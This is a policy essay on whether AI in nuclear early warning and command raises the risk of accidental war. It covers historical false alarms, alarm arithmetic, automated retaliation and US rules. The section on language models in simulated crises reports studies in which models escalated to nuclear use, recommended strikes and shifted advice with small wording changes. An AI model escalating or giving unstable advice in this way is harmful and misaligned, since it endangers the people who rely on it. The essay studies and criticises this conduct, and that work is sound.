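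Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies exactly what the sensors would report during one. That depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI that relied on NORAD's central computer would have made this mistake, but one that queried each radar and satellite directly could have found in seconds that their data contradicted the tape. People also found the contradiction within minutes.

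A chip that cost less than fifty cents caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly turned some zeros into twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified papers. At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

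NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, but missile counts kept appearing on the displays. SAC's showed 2,020 land-based missiles, then the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and a later count showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and two minutes later Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert at 2:58.

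Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people recognised the data as false within minutes and took no irrevocable step. The officers had three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. Podvig is more critical, because officers who could see direct sensor data showing no attack still gave a lot of weight to the faulty display. He finds no reasonable explanation for why they didn't end the episode much earlier.

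What happened next supports him. NORAD installed software to recognise the error if it recurred, but the software did not immediately identify it on 6 June, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft, even though NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault at the time. Nobody came near a launch on either day, but the 3 June warning took half an hour to cancel, although NORAD had contradicted it within three minutes.

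NORAD fixed this without machine learning. It added programs that traced each message from input to output, a display of what it was sending to the other command posts (which it had lacked), and a test message without any missile numbers. AI might have made that night worse. Podvig asks readers to imagine, in place of the random numbers, an assessment screen generated by a sophisticated algorithm that NORAD could not explain over the telephone. The officers doubted the data partly because it made no sense, and software that turns scattered inputs into a coherent summary could have removed that clue.

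On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported a handful of American missiles, apparently because of sunlight on clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that received the data, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension in which the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, so calm relations cannot explain his doubts. The Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so the popular story that Petrov saved the world is exaggerated.

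AI could have helped more in 1983 than in 1979 or 1980. A classifier trained on enough cloud reflections might have rejected the signal before it reached Petrov, though with too few examples it might have reported five missiles with high confidence. A modern language model could repeat the argument about five missiles, which appears in many accounts, but the next strange alarm will probably call for a different argument.

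Russia's sensors worked during the false alarm of January 1995. By the usual account, its radar picked up a rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and the rocket's flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Better analysis of the radar signal would have helped only a little, because the object really was a large rocket. An AI could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice, but any officer with a copy could have done the same.

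People caught all four false alarms, but four successes in four attempts are too few to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rate as high as one in two. Their success also depended on conditions that AI could remove. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, someone could consult a source that did not share the fault, and had a reason to do so. If a fusion system replaces the separate displays, or if automation bias leaves officers with no wish to look at them, human checks will catch fewer false alarms than they did.

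### What an alarm is worth

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends on how often attacks happen as well as on how good the sensor is. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 1,000,000, that the system detects a real attack 99% of the time, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is true equals the chance of a detected attack divided by the chance of any alarm:

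0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

That is about 0.1%. In a million days, this system would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true one.

The chance of attack is an invented figure. The false-alarm rate is fairly generous, because the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater list for 1979 and 1980 averaged about one every 160 days. The table shows how the answer changes with the equipment and the political situation. With two sensors, each has the original false-alarm rate, and an alarm counts only if both report an attack.

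| Chance of attack that day | One sensor | One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | Two independent sensors | Two sensors that share half their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Crisis, 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% | 66% |

On an ordinary day, even a tenfold improvement leaves 99 alarms in 100 false. An officer who assumes the alarm is false will nearly always be right, which is roughly what happened in 1979 and 1980. In a crisis, the same alarm should be taken seriously, because 91% of the improved sensor's alarms are real. But a leader who treats the alarm as certain will be wrong about one time in eleven. The real error rate may be higher, because the calculation holds the false-alarm rate constant, whereas in a crisis both sides move forces, jam signals and launch things they would otherwise have left on the ground.

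Adding a second independent sensor strengthens a warning far more than a tenfold improvement in the first. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both will do so on the same day by chance only once in a million days. This is why the United States wants warning from both satellites and radars. But if half of the false alarms have a cause that fools both sensors, a joint false alarm comes about once in 2,000 days, and an alarm from both is only about twice as strong a sign of attack as an alarm from one. If one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, or if engineers train two models on the same simulated attacks, the conclusions may not be independent even though the sensors are. The command posts had a similar problem in 1980, when several screens showed false readings that had all passed through the same equipment at NORAD.

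### Language models in simulated crises

A false warning or bad advice in a crisis could lead to nuclear war by mistake. Researchers have studied the risk of bad advice by having language models play war games.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, with 27 possible actions ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of all actions. The share was about 7% for a base version of GPT-4, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

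Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared three GPT models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. Their game was about a clash between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and had two moves and 21 possible actions. It had no nuclear option, so it can't show how often the models or the experts would use nuclear weapons. The researchers simulated 80 games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change how they played.

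These models are long obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent ones, since superseded as well, and found far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and escalated to threatening a strategic strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model made even a symbolic concession.

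The rules account for some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and 17% of those without one, but the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out wars. The other two resulted from a rule that, with a probability of 5% to 15%, raised a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs without telling the opponent it was an accident. Human players who wanted to win might have behaved similarly, but there were none for comparison. The 95% figure therefore describes how these models behaved under these rules and is not a forecast.

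Two other experiments from 2026 come closer to the advisory role that governments say they want for AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five responses in 76 crisis scenarios, varying the country and the wording and repeating each question five times. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine.

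Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a much cruder problem. The model advised a country whose enemy could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions told the model to win and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language. When the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Instructing it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93%. Because the game rewards launching so heavily, it cannot measure how often a model would recommend a launch in a real crisis, but it shows that seemingly harmless changes in wording can reverse the advice.

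In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that the alarm is overdone and that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. A short instruction to think about de-escalation first cut the score by 57% and reduced nuclear actions to zero.

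Their result shows that a model's tendency to escalate can be changed. It is weaker evidence about nuclear use, which was already rare in their game, at 0.08 actions per country per run, or about six actions across ten runs. Seeing none in another ten runs does not show that nuclear use could not recur. The ease of the remedy is also a little worrying. If adding fewer than fifty words can make a model more cautious, a careless or hostile edit of the same length could make it less cautious, and a foreign government would have no way of knowing which instructions were in use.

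When a system only advises, the risk is roughly the chance that it gives bad advice multiplied by the chance that people follow it. These experiments provide evidence about the first but do not measure the second. They also test how models respond to a crisis, whereas a warning officer has to decide whether there is an attack at all. Still, a game can prove that a failure is possible and expose instability that a busy staff would miss. A planner who asks for options once and gets a confident answer cannot tell that the same question would have produced a different answer a minute later. Asking several times in different words would reveal the problem with little effort.

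### The case for more AI

Supporters of AI in warning and decision support think it would make mistakes rarer, and the arithmetic partly supports them. Hart and Goldwater describe a standing dilemma in which sensors sensitive enough not to miss any launch also pick up a great deal else. Turning the sensitivity down reduces false alarms but makes missed attacks more likely. A better classifier can reduce both errors at once. In the first half of 1980, American duty officers held about twelve missile display conferences a day, so such software would have had plenty of routine work to take over. Not using it would also carry a risk, because the work would be left to older software and to people who have to read more data than before.

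The second benefit is more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that AI could provide this by processing satellite and radar data faster, and Lin notes that AI could help to resolve conflicting signals. If a 15-minute warning leaves the President five minutes to decide, saving two minutes on assessment would leave seven. But the President gains nothing if planners use those two minutes to speed up the launch procedure instead, and is worse off if the saving comes from dropping the call to the radar site.

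Machines also do not get tired. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:25 a.m., when few people are fully alert, and software would compare two data feeds as reliably then as at noon. Elbaum and Panter add that language models can generate ideas without human emotion. That is an advantage when watching a screen, but it may not be when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Lin thinks people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make such decisions, and Payne suggests a lack of fear may be one reason his models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily.

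The most attractive proposal is to use AI as a check on launch, with a program that looks for evidence that an alarm is false. Suppose it recognises nine false alarms in ten and wrongly flags one real attack in 100 as false. That would give the tenfold improvement shown in the table and reduce detection only from 99% to 98%. But an enemy might learn how to make the program flag a real attack as false. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry in 1980, when they asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. The danger is greatest for forces that must launch quickly or be lost, and much smaller for submarines.

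All these benefits depend on how people react to a better machine. With the system that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, a false warning reaches the leadership once in 100,000 days if officers wrongly pass on one false alarm in 100. If a new system raises a tenth as many false alarms, but officers trust it so much that they pass on one in five, a false warning reaches the leadership once in 50,000 days, twice as often as before. False warnings would reach the leadership as often as before if officers became ten times as likely to believe a false alarm, and nobody has measured how much their trust would grow.

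Whether AI makes nuclear war by mistake more likely therefore depends largely on how it is designed. Software should reduce the risk if it adds an independent assessment and leaves the original data in view. The risk could rise if the software merges the sources into a single assessment, even one that is more accurate in ordinary conditions. Public evidence does not show which design will prevail, but the second is easier to sell because it offers speed and a simpler display.

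### From a false alarm to a war

An error that gets past the warning officers is still several steps from a launch. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June 1980 incidents had brought the United States close to nuclear war, and noted that there had never been a missile attack conference, the level that includes the President. How much an error matters also depends on whether the country might launch on warning.

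Even a false alarm that people catch can be dangerous. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines, a command aircraft took off and, by PBS's account, Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Hart and Goldwater considered the bomber alert prudent, and outside a crisis it probably was. During a confrontation, the other side might see the same activity and conclude that an attack was more likely than it had thought. That change in expectations moves an alarm from 0.1% to 50% credible, so a false alarm in one country can make a false alarm in another more believable. AI would add to this danger if it shortened the time in which either side could notice the mistake. Uncaught errors do raise the chance of nuclear use, but nobody can say by how much, and most of the added risk falls in a crisis.

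A mistake by one nuclear-armed country endangers the countries its missiles would hit. The Soviet leadership complained about the 1979 false alarm, according to the National Security Archive, although the faulty computer was in Colorado and no weapon had moved toward the Soviet Union. A sceptic could accept this and still doubt that diplomacy is needed, because even without foreign urging, every government has an overwhelming reason to avoid starting a nuclear war by accident.

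That reason is strong, but governments also fear missing a real attack, and measures against one error often make the other more likely. A state that misses an attack suffers most of the harm itself, while a mistaken launch also harms the country it hits. A government may therefore accept more false alarms, or a faster and less careful procedure, than its rivals would like. Some remedies also depend on other countries. Russia, for example, could not have known what the Norwegian rocket was unless Norway told it. Most of the repairs after 1980 needed no other country's consent, including NORAD's new message format and added display. But the United States cannot make such repairs in Russian or Chinese warning centres, so its safety depends partly on whether those governments make them.

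## Whether renouncing automated retaliation would weaken deterrence

Automated retaliation needs no new decision by national leaders after an attack. Hardly anyone defends it in public, but there is a serious argument that a state without it is easier to attack. If that argument is right, renouncing automated retaliation would make the United States less safe, and weaker nuclear powers would have good reason to refuse to do the same.

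### Commitment and chance

A government may fear decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications before they can order a response. Many of its missiles might survive with nobody able to order their launch. An enemy who expected this could come to see a first strike as the safest way out of a crisis. If the missiles would reliably launch anyway, killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation.

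Even leaders who survive a nuclear attack may not retaliate, because deterrence has already failed and firing back might only bring another attack. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is even less believable when the provocation is less than a nuclear attack, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how to make such threats credible. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) draws on his comparison with a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car should win, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash.

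Schelling also wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still make one more likely, for instance by putting forces on hair-trigger alert, and the other side may give way to end the danger. With the older methods, a person still has to decide to launch, unless there is an accident. An automated system removes that decision and would launch even if the result were suicidal. It also leaves something to chance because it may malfunction.

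### What Perimeter does

As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union came closer to automated retaliation than any other state. Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that "Dead Hand" refers to a general approach to nuclear command, which Russia by all indications still follows. Once early-warning systems detected an attack, the Soviet leadership could issue a preliminary command that enabled command posts to transmit a launch order later, but did not itself launch anything. The posts would then wait for the leadership to give the launch order. If they lost contact with the leadership and had positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could issue the order themselves.

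Perimeter, strictly speaking, is one of several means of delivering a launch order. Rockets carrying communications equipment instead of warheads would fly over the country and broadcast the order, and surviving missiles would launch from their silos without any action by their crews. This part is automatic, but *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command, said people in a protected command post made the final decision.

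Sources disagree on whether the system can bypass those officers. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the defence industry, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would have switched it on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, stated that the Soviet Union never built it. Podvig now writes that an automatic mode existed in the 1980s but that the Soviet Union did not operate the system that way. The two accounts differ on what the equipment could do, but in both the Soviet Union relied on people to decide whether to retaliate.

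Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on a later upgrade, has written that the system can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. In the automatic mode, no officer would need to approve the launch once the leadership had switched it on. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) documents a large upgrade of one command bunker in the Urals between 2018 and 2024, including more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Podvig rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off, and sees no sign that the bunker's function has changed. The evidence of construction does not show whether Khalin is right. If he is, the automatic mode is hard to reconcile with Russia's 2026 pledge of human involvement.

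Podvig thinks the difference between the modes is small, because a wire could replace an officer deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on. He worries more about automation earlier in the sequence, when someone assesses the warning data and issues the preliminary command. He is right about an officer who merely obeys the light, but people do not always obey, as an episode he takes from Yarynich's book shows. The Soviet missile forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. A circuit would have raised readiness in every missile division, but only one division followed the procedure and did so. The others recognised the error.

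Perimeter may have made a hasty Soviet launch less likely, because leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on warning. It could have this effect even if it was secret. But it could not convince an enemy that Soviet leaders had committed themselves to retaliating unless the enemy knew about it, and a KPBS (2009) broadcast described a system that few people had known of until recently. Perimeter is therefore good evidence that a government can fear decapitation, but weak evidence that automated threats frighten opponents.

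### An American dead hand

Two American writers on deterrence, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), went further than the Soviet designers. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the President too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and give the order. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch.

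They saw four possible solutions. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could put its rivals under the same time pressure until they agreed to arms control. Or it could build a command system based on AI. The President would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect the attack, pick a response and direct the forces.

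This would be more dangerous than Perimeter. Soviet command posts needed confirmation such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The American system would act on its own assessment of an inbound attack. That would be automated launch on warning, using the kind of data that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Lowther and McGiffin are more tentative than their title suggests. They say that the United States "may need" such a system, and they admit that AI cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as it learned the board game Go. They care more about shrinking decision time than about which remedy Washington picks.

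O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was not new. Over a long flight, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning, though less idea of where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington, as they could during the Cold War. The reply is persuasive about gliders and torpedoes but less reassuring about cruise missiles, because Washington is still vulnerable to them.

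O'Brien also doubted that a computer could handle the confusion of a war in which sensors fail and the enemy feeds them false data. AI has improved enormously since 2019, which weakens his general doubts about its ability, but better reasoning cannot restore a data feed that the enemy has destroyed.

Letting a human supervisor stop the system would help only a little. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes an experiment in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroborating evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they told the researchers they had seen corroborating evidence, though there was none. A reliable veto would also defeat the purpose of automating retaliation, because an enemy who believed in the veto could again hope that a human would choose not to retaliate.

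### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched on.

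The first two experiments used members of the public and showed each person one version. The first experiment explicitly stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second omitted that sentence because a real system might have an override. The third used Members of Parliament (MPs) and, because there were so few of them, showed each of them both versions in random order.

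| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | higher with automation | about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to defy the threat | lower: 20% "strongly opposed" defying it, against 10.9% without automation | no significant difference | about 9 points lower with automation |
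| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

The results support the idea that automation makes a threat more effective, but only partly support Schelling's explanation. His commitment argument implies that people give way because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs gave way more often without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The MPs also saw both versions, and may have reacted to the contrast.

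The scenario favored automation in one respect, because participants' own intelligence agencies told them that the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy with good reason to suspect a bluff. Even with the intelligence agencies' assurance, between 42% and 47% of the first group supported defying the threat.

The experiments were also about coercion. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), calls Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system and contrasts it with using automation to shield an invasion. The British results apply directly only to the second use. They do not show whether an American dead hand would discourage a strike on Washington, which is what Lowther and McGiffin wanted it to do.

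Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that some states may be tempted to automate and that others should prepare for this, but they expressly do not recommend automation. A threat can work and still be unwise, because part of its force may come from the danger it creates. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about as much as it raised the perceived chance of a deliberate one. If the fear of a mistake is justified, the threatening state is running that risk too. Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken also fails if both drivers do it, and two automated systems facing each other could turn one malfunction into a full exchange. If neither side could call off its system, surviving leaders could not easily arrange a ceasefire.

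Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a decapitating attack is 1 in 10,000 per year and that automating retaliation would halve it. The system would then prevent more nuclear wars than it started only if it launched by mistake less than once in 20,000 years, and no test could establish that it was that reliable.

### Whether the United States has this problem

Renouncing automated retaliation would weaken American deterrence only if an enemy believed it could prevent retaliation by attacking the President and the command system. Automation would also have to be a better remedy than the alternatives.

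Deterrence does not need certainty. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 unit from a first strike that met no response and lose 100 units if retaliation followed. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, striking pays only when

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 100

which means that *p* must be below about 1%. An enemy who was 90% sure of silencing the American command system would still face a 10% chance of retaliation, ten times what is needed to deter it. Automation could raise that to 90%, but it would be deterring an attack that made no sense already.

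In a severe crisis, however, an enemy may think there is a 50% chance that the United States is about to attack. Striking first may then look safer than waiting, if it would leave only a 10% chance of retaliation. It would not look safer if retaliation were nearly certain. This is the strongest argument for automation, and it depends on American command being fragile enough for an enemy to hope that a first strike would make retaliation so unlikely.

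O'Brien points out that the United States always has ballistic missile submarines at sea. A submarine that survives an attack still needs an order to retaliate. If the President is killed, the authority to give that order passes by law with the presidency to the Vice President, then to the Speaker of the House and then to a long list of other officials. Command aircraft exist to transmit orders if the ground stations are destroyed. To prevent retaliation, an enemy would have to eliminate or cut off every successor and every aircraft, and be confident that it had done so.

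Submarines also give the survivors time. Lowther and McGiffin worry about a President with six minutes to decide, but a submarine crew can wait for hours or days while officials establish who is in charge. The details of American wartime succession and communications are secret, so outsiders cannot rule out a serious gap. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and either would reduce any such gap without giving a machine the power to launch.

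The United States would probably lose very little by renouncing automated retaliation. It would give up whatever deterrence comes from an enemy's suspicion that it has such a system, but that cannot be worth much, since Washington already promises to keep a human in the loop. It would also give up the freedom to build such a system if its submarines became easy to find. That freedom is worth more, but a government could withdraw from a political promise if the facts changed. No known programme would have to stop. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses at the Pentagon.

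### Weaker nuclear powers

A state with few missiles, no dependable submarines and one indispensable leader has much more reason to fear decapitation. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders without a secure ability to strike back might see automation as a deterrent. North Korea, the obvious example, has a 2022 law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though "automatic" could mean that officers follow standing orders. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that a revised constitution published in November 2026 strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces. Making the system more dependent on Kim might increase what an enemy hopes to gain by killing him.

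Such a leader could delegate authority to officers instead. But a dictator may worry that an officer with launch authority will disobey, or use it in a coup, and may trust a machine more. Automation would therefore appeal most to states that are also likely to have the poorest sensors and the least chance to test their software, which would make it least safe there.

Russia is a less clear case. It has submarines and mobile missiles, so its forces do not need automation to survive, but its leaders may still fear for the chain of command. Khodorkovsky cites the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks that a state as hierarchical as Russia has always feared collapse if its leadership were destroyed.

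### The price of asking others

The United States has good reason to want other states to renounce automated retaliation, since their mistakes could destroy American cities and they could threaten its allies. But some of them would be giving up more than the United States would. An American promise is worth making for its own sake. Because the United States would give up little, it has reason to make the promise early, but other states will not offer much in return.

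The United States has already promised most of what renouncing automated retaliation would require. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, included the words "In all cases", so the 2026 report did not introduce them, and the newer text looks narrower than the old one. Washington therefore has a reason to state plainly that its promise still holds if the President is dead.

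A wider rule that required a fresh decision by national leaders would prohibit Britain's "letters of last resort" as well as automated retaliation. In these letters, each Prime Minister leaves sealed instructions for submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed. O'Brien recommends that the United States use the same method instead of a machine. A better rule would require a person to judge whether an attack has happened and decide whether to send the launch order, but would allow that person to be an officer acting on authority given earlier. Russia could then keep Perimeter as Yarynich described it and give up only the automatic mode.

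This would still not reassure a government that expects the United States to attack its leaders. Lowther and McGiffin write that after Washington learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. A similar assurance today would address the fear that makes automation attractive. But it would restrict American war plans, so it would be a bigger concession than renouncing a system the United States does not have.

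## Limits the United States sets for itself

The existing promise to keep a human in the loop is a unilateral limit, and renouncing automated retaliation would be another. A government can adopt such limits quickly because it needs no one else's consent, but it can drop them just as quickly if their legal form allows.

A policy statement, such as a sentence in a posture review, announces what the government intends, and officials can replace it. A presidential memorandum or a Pentagon directive is an order to the people who build and run the systems. They must obey it while it is in force, but the President or the Secretary of Defense can cancel it with a signature. A statute lasts until Congress passes another one, over the President's veto if necessary. Of the three, only a statute can bind a President, and only if it commands or forbids something.

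### Where the American rules stand

| Rule | Form | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind a President? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop, 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy statement | Restated in new words in May 2026 | No |
| October 2024 national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) and its framework | Presidential directive | Memorandum rescinded in June 2026 | No, it bound only agencies |
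| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, 2023 version | Pentagon directive | President ordered an update in June 2026 | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 defence act | Statute that states a policy | In force | Hardly, since it forbids nothing outright |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, 2023 | Bill | Never became law | It would have barred spending |
| Launch ban in the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill | Bill | Not law | Yes, if enacted |

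Under the Trump administration, the promise of a human in the loop has kept most of its wording but appears to have lost legal force. The framework accompanying President Biden's 2024 memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use, which turned the 2022 promise into an order. In May 2026 the new administration repeated the promise in its report to the NPT conference. A month later it issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which rescinds and replaces the Biden memorandum, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet objects to "ideological mandates" and to dependence on single vendors. It gives no sign that anyone wanted to drop the nuclear rule, but the framework depended on the memorandum and presumably lapsed with it. Unless secret guidance repeats the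 rule, the promise is now only a policy statement.

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and a senior review before the Pentagon develops or fields one. It covers weapons, so it does little about warning software or advice to the President. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive, and called for annual reviews after that. Annual reviews help a rule keep up with the technology, but they also give foreign governments less reason to count on it lasting.

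Section 1638 is a weak form of statute. Its heading, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), calls it a "Sense of Congress", and the Federation of American Scientists describes it as a statement of policy. Besides the clause on positive human action, it says that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards through how weapons function or how crews validate messages from their commanders. It attaches no penalty and withholds no money. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications.

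The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act added more provisions on military AI. Those the Institute for Law & AI considers most notable include a steering committee on future AI, a framework for assessing models and a policy on waivers from the autonomous weapons rules. They apply across the Pentagon, and none of them bans AI in nuclear launch.

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, which would have denied the Pentagon money to use autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or select targets for one. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar rule into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. The draft prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control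 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The launch ban seems to have caused little argument. Senator Elissa Slotkin, whose own bill contained one, said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* that language enters the base text only when both parties agree to it. The wider rules had less support in the House, whose draft did not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from its own bill and the one the House had passed. The launch ban will become law only if it is in the version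 that both chambers pass and the President signs.

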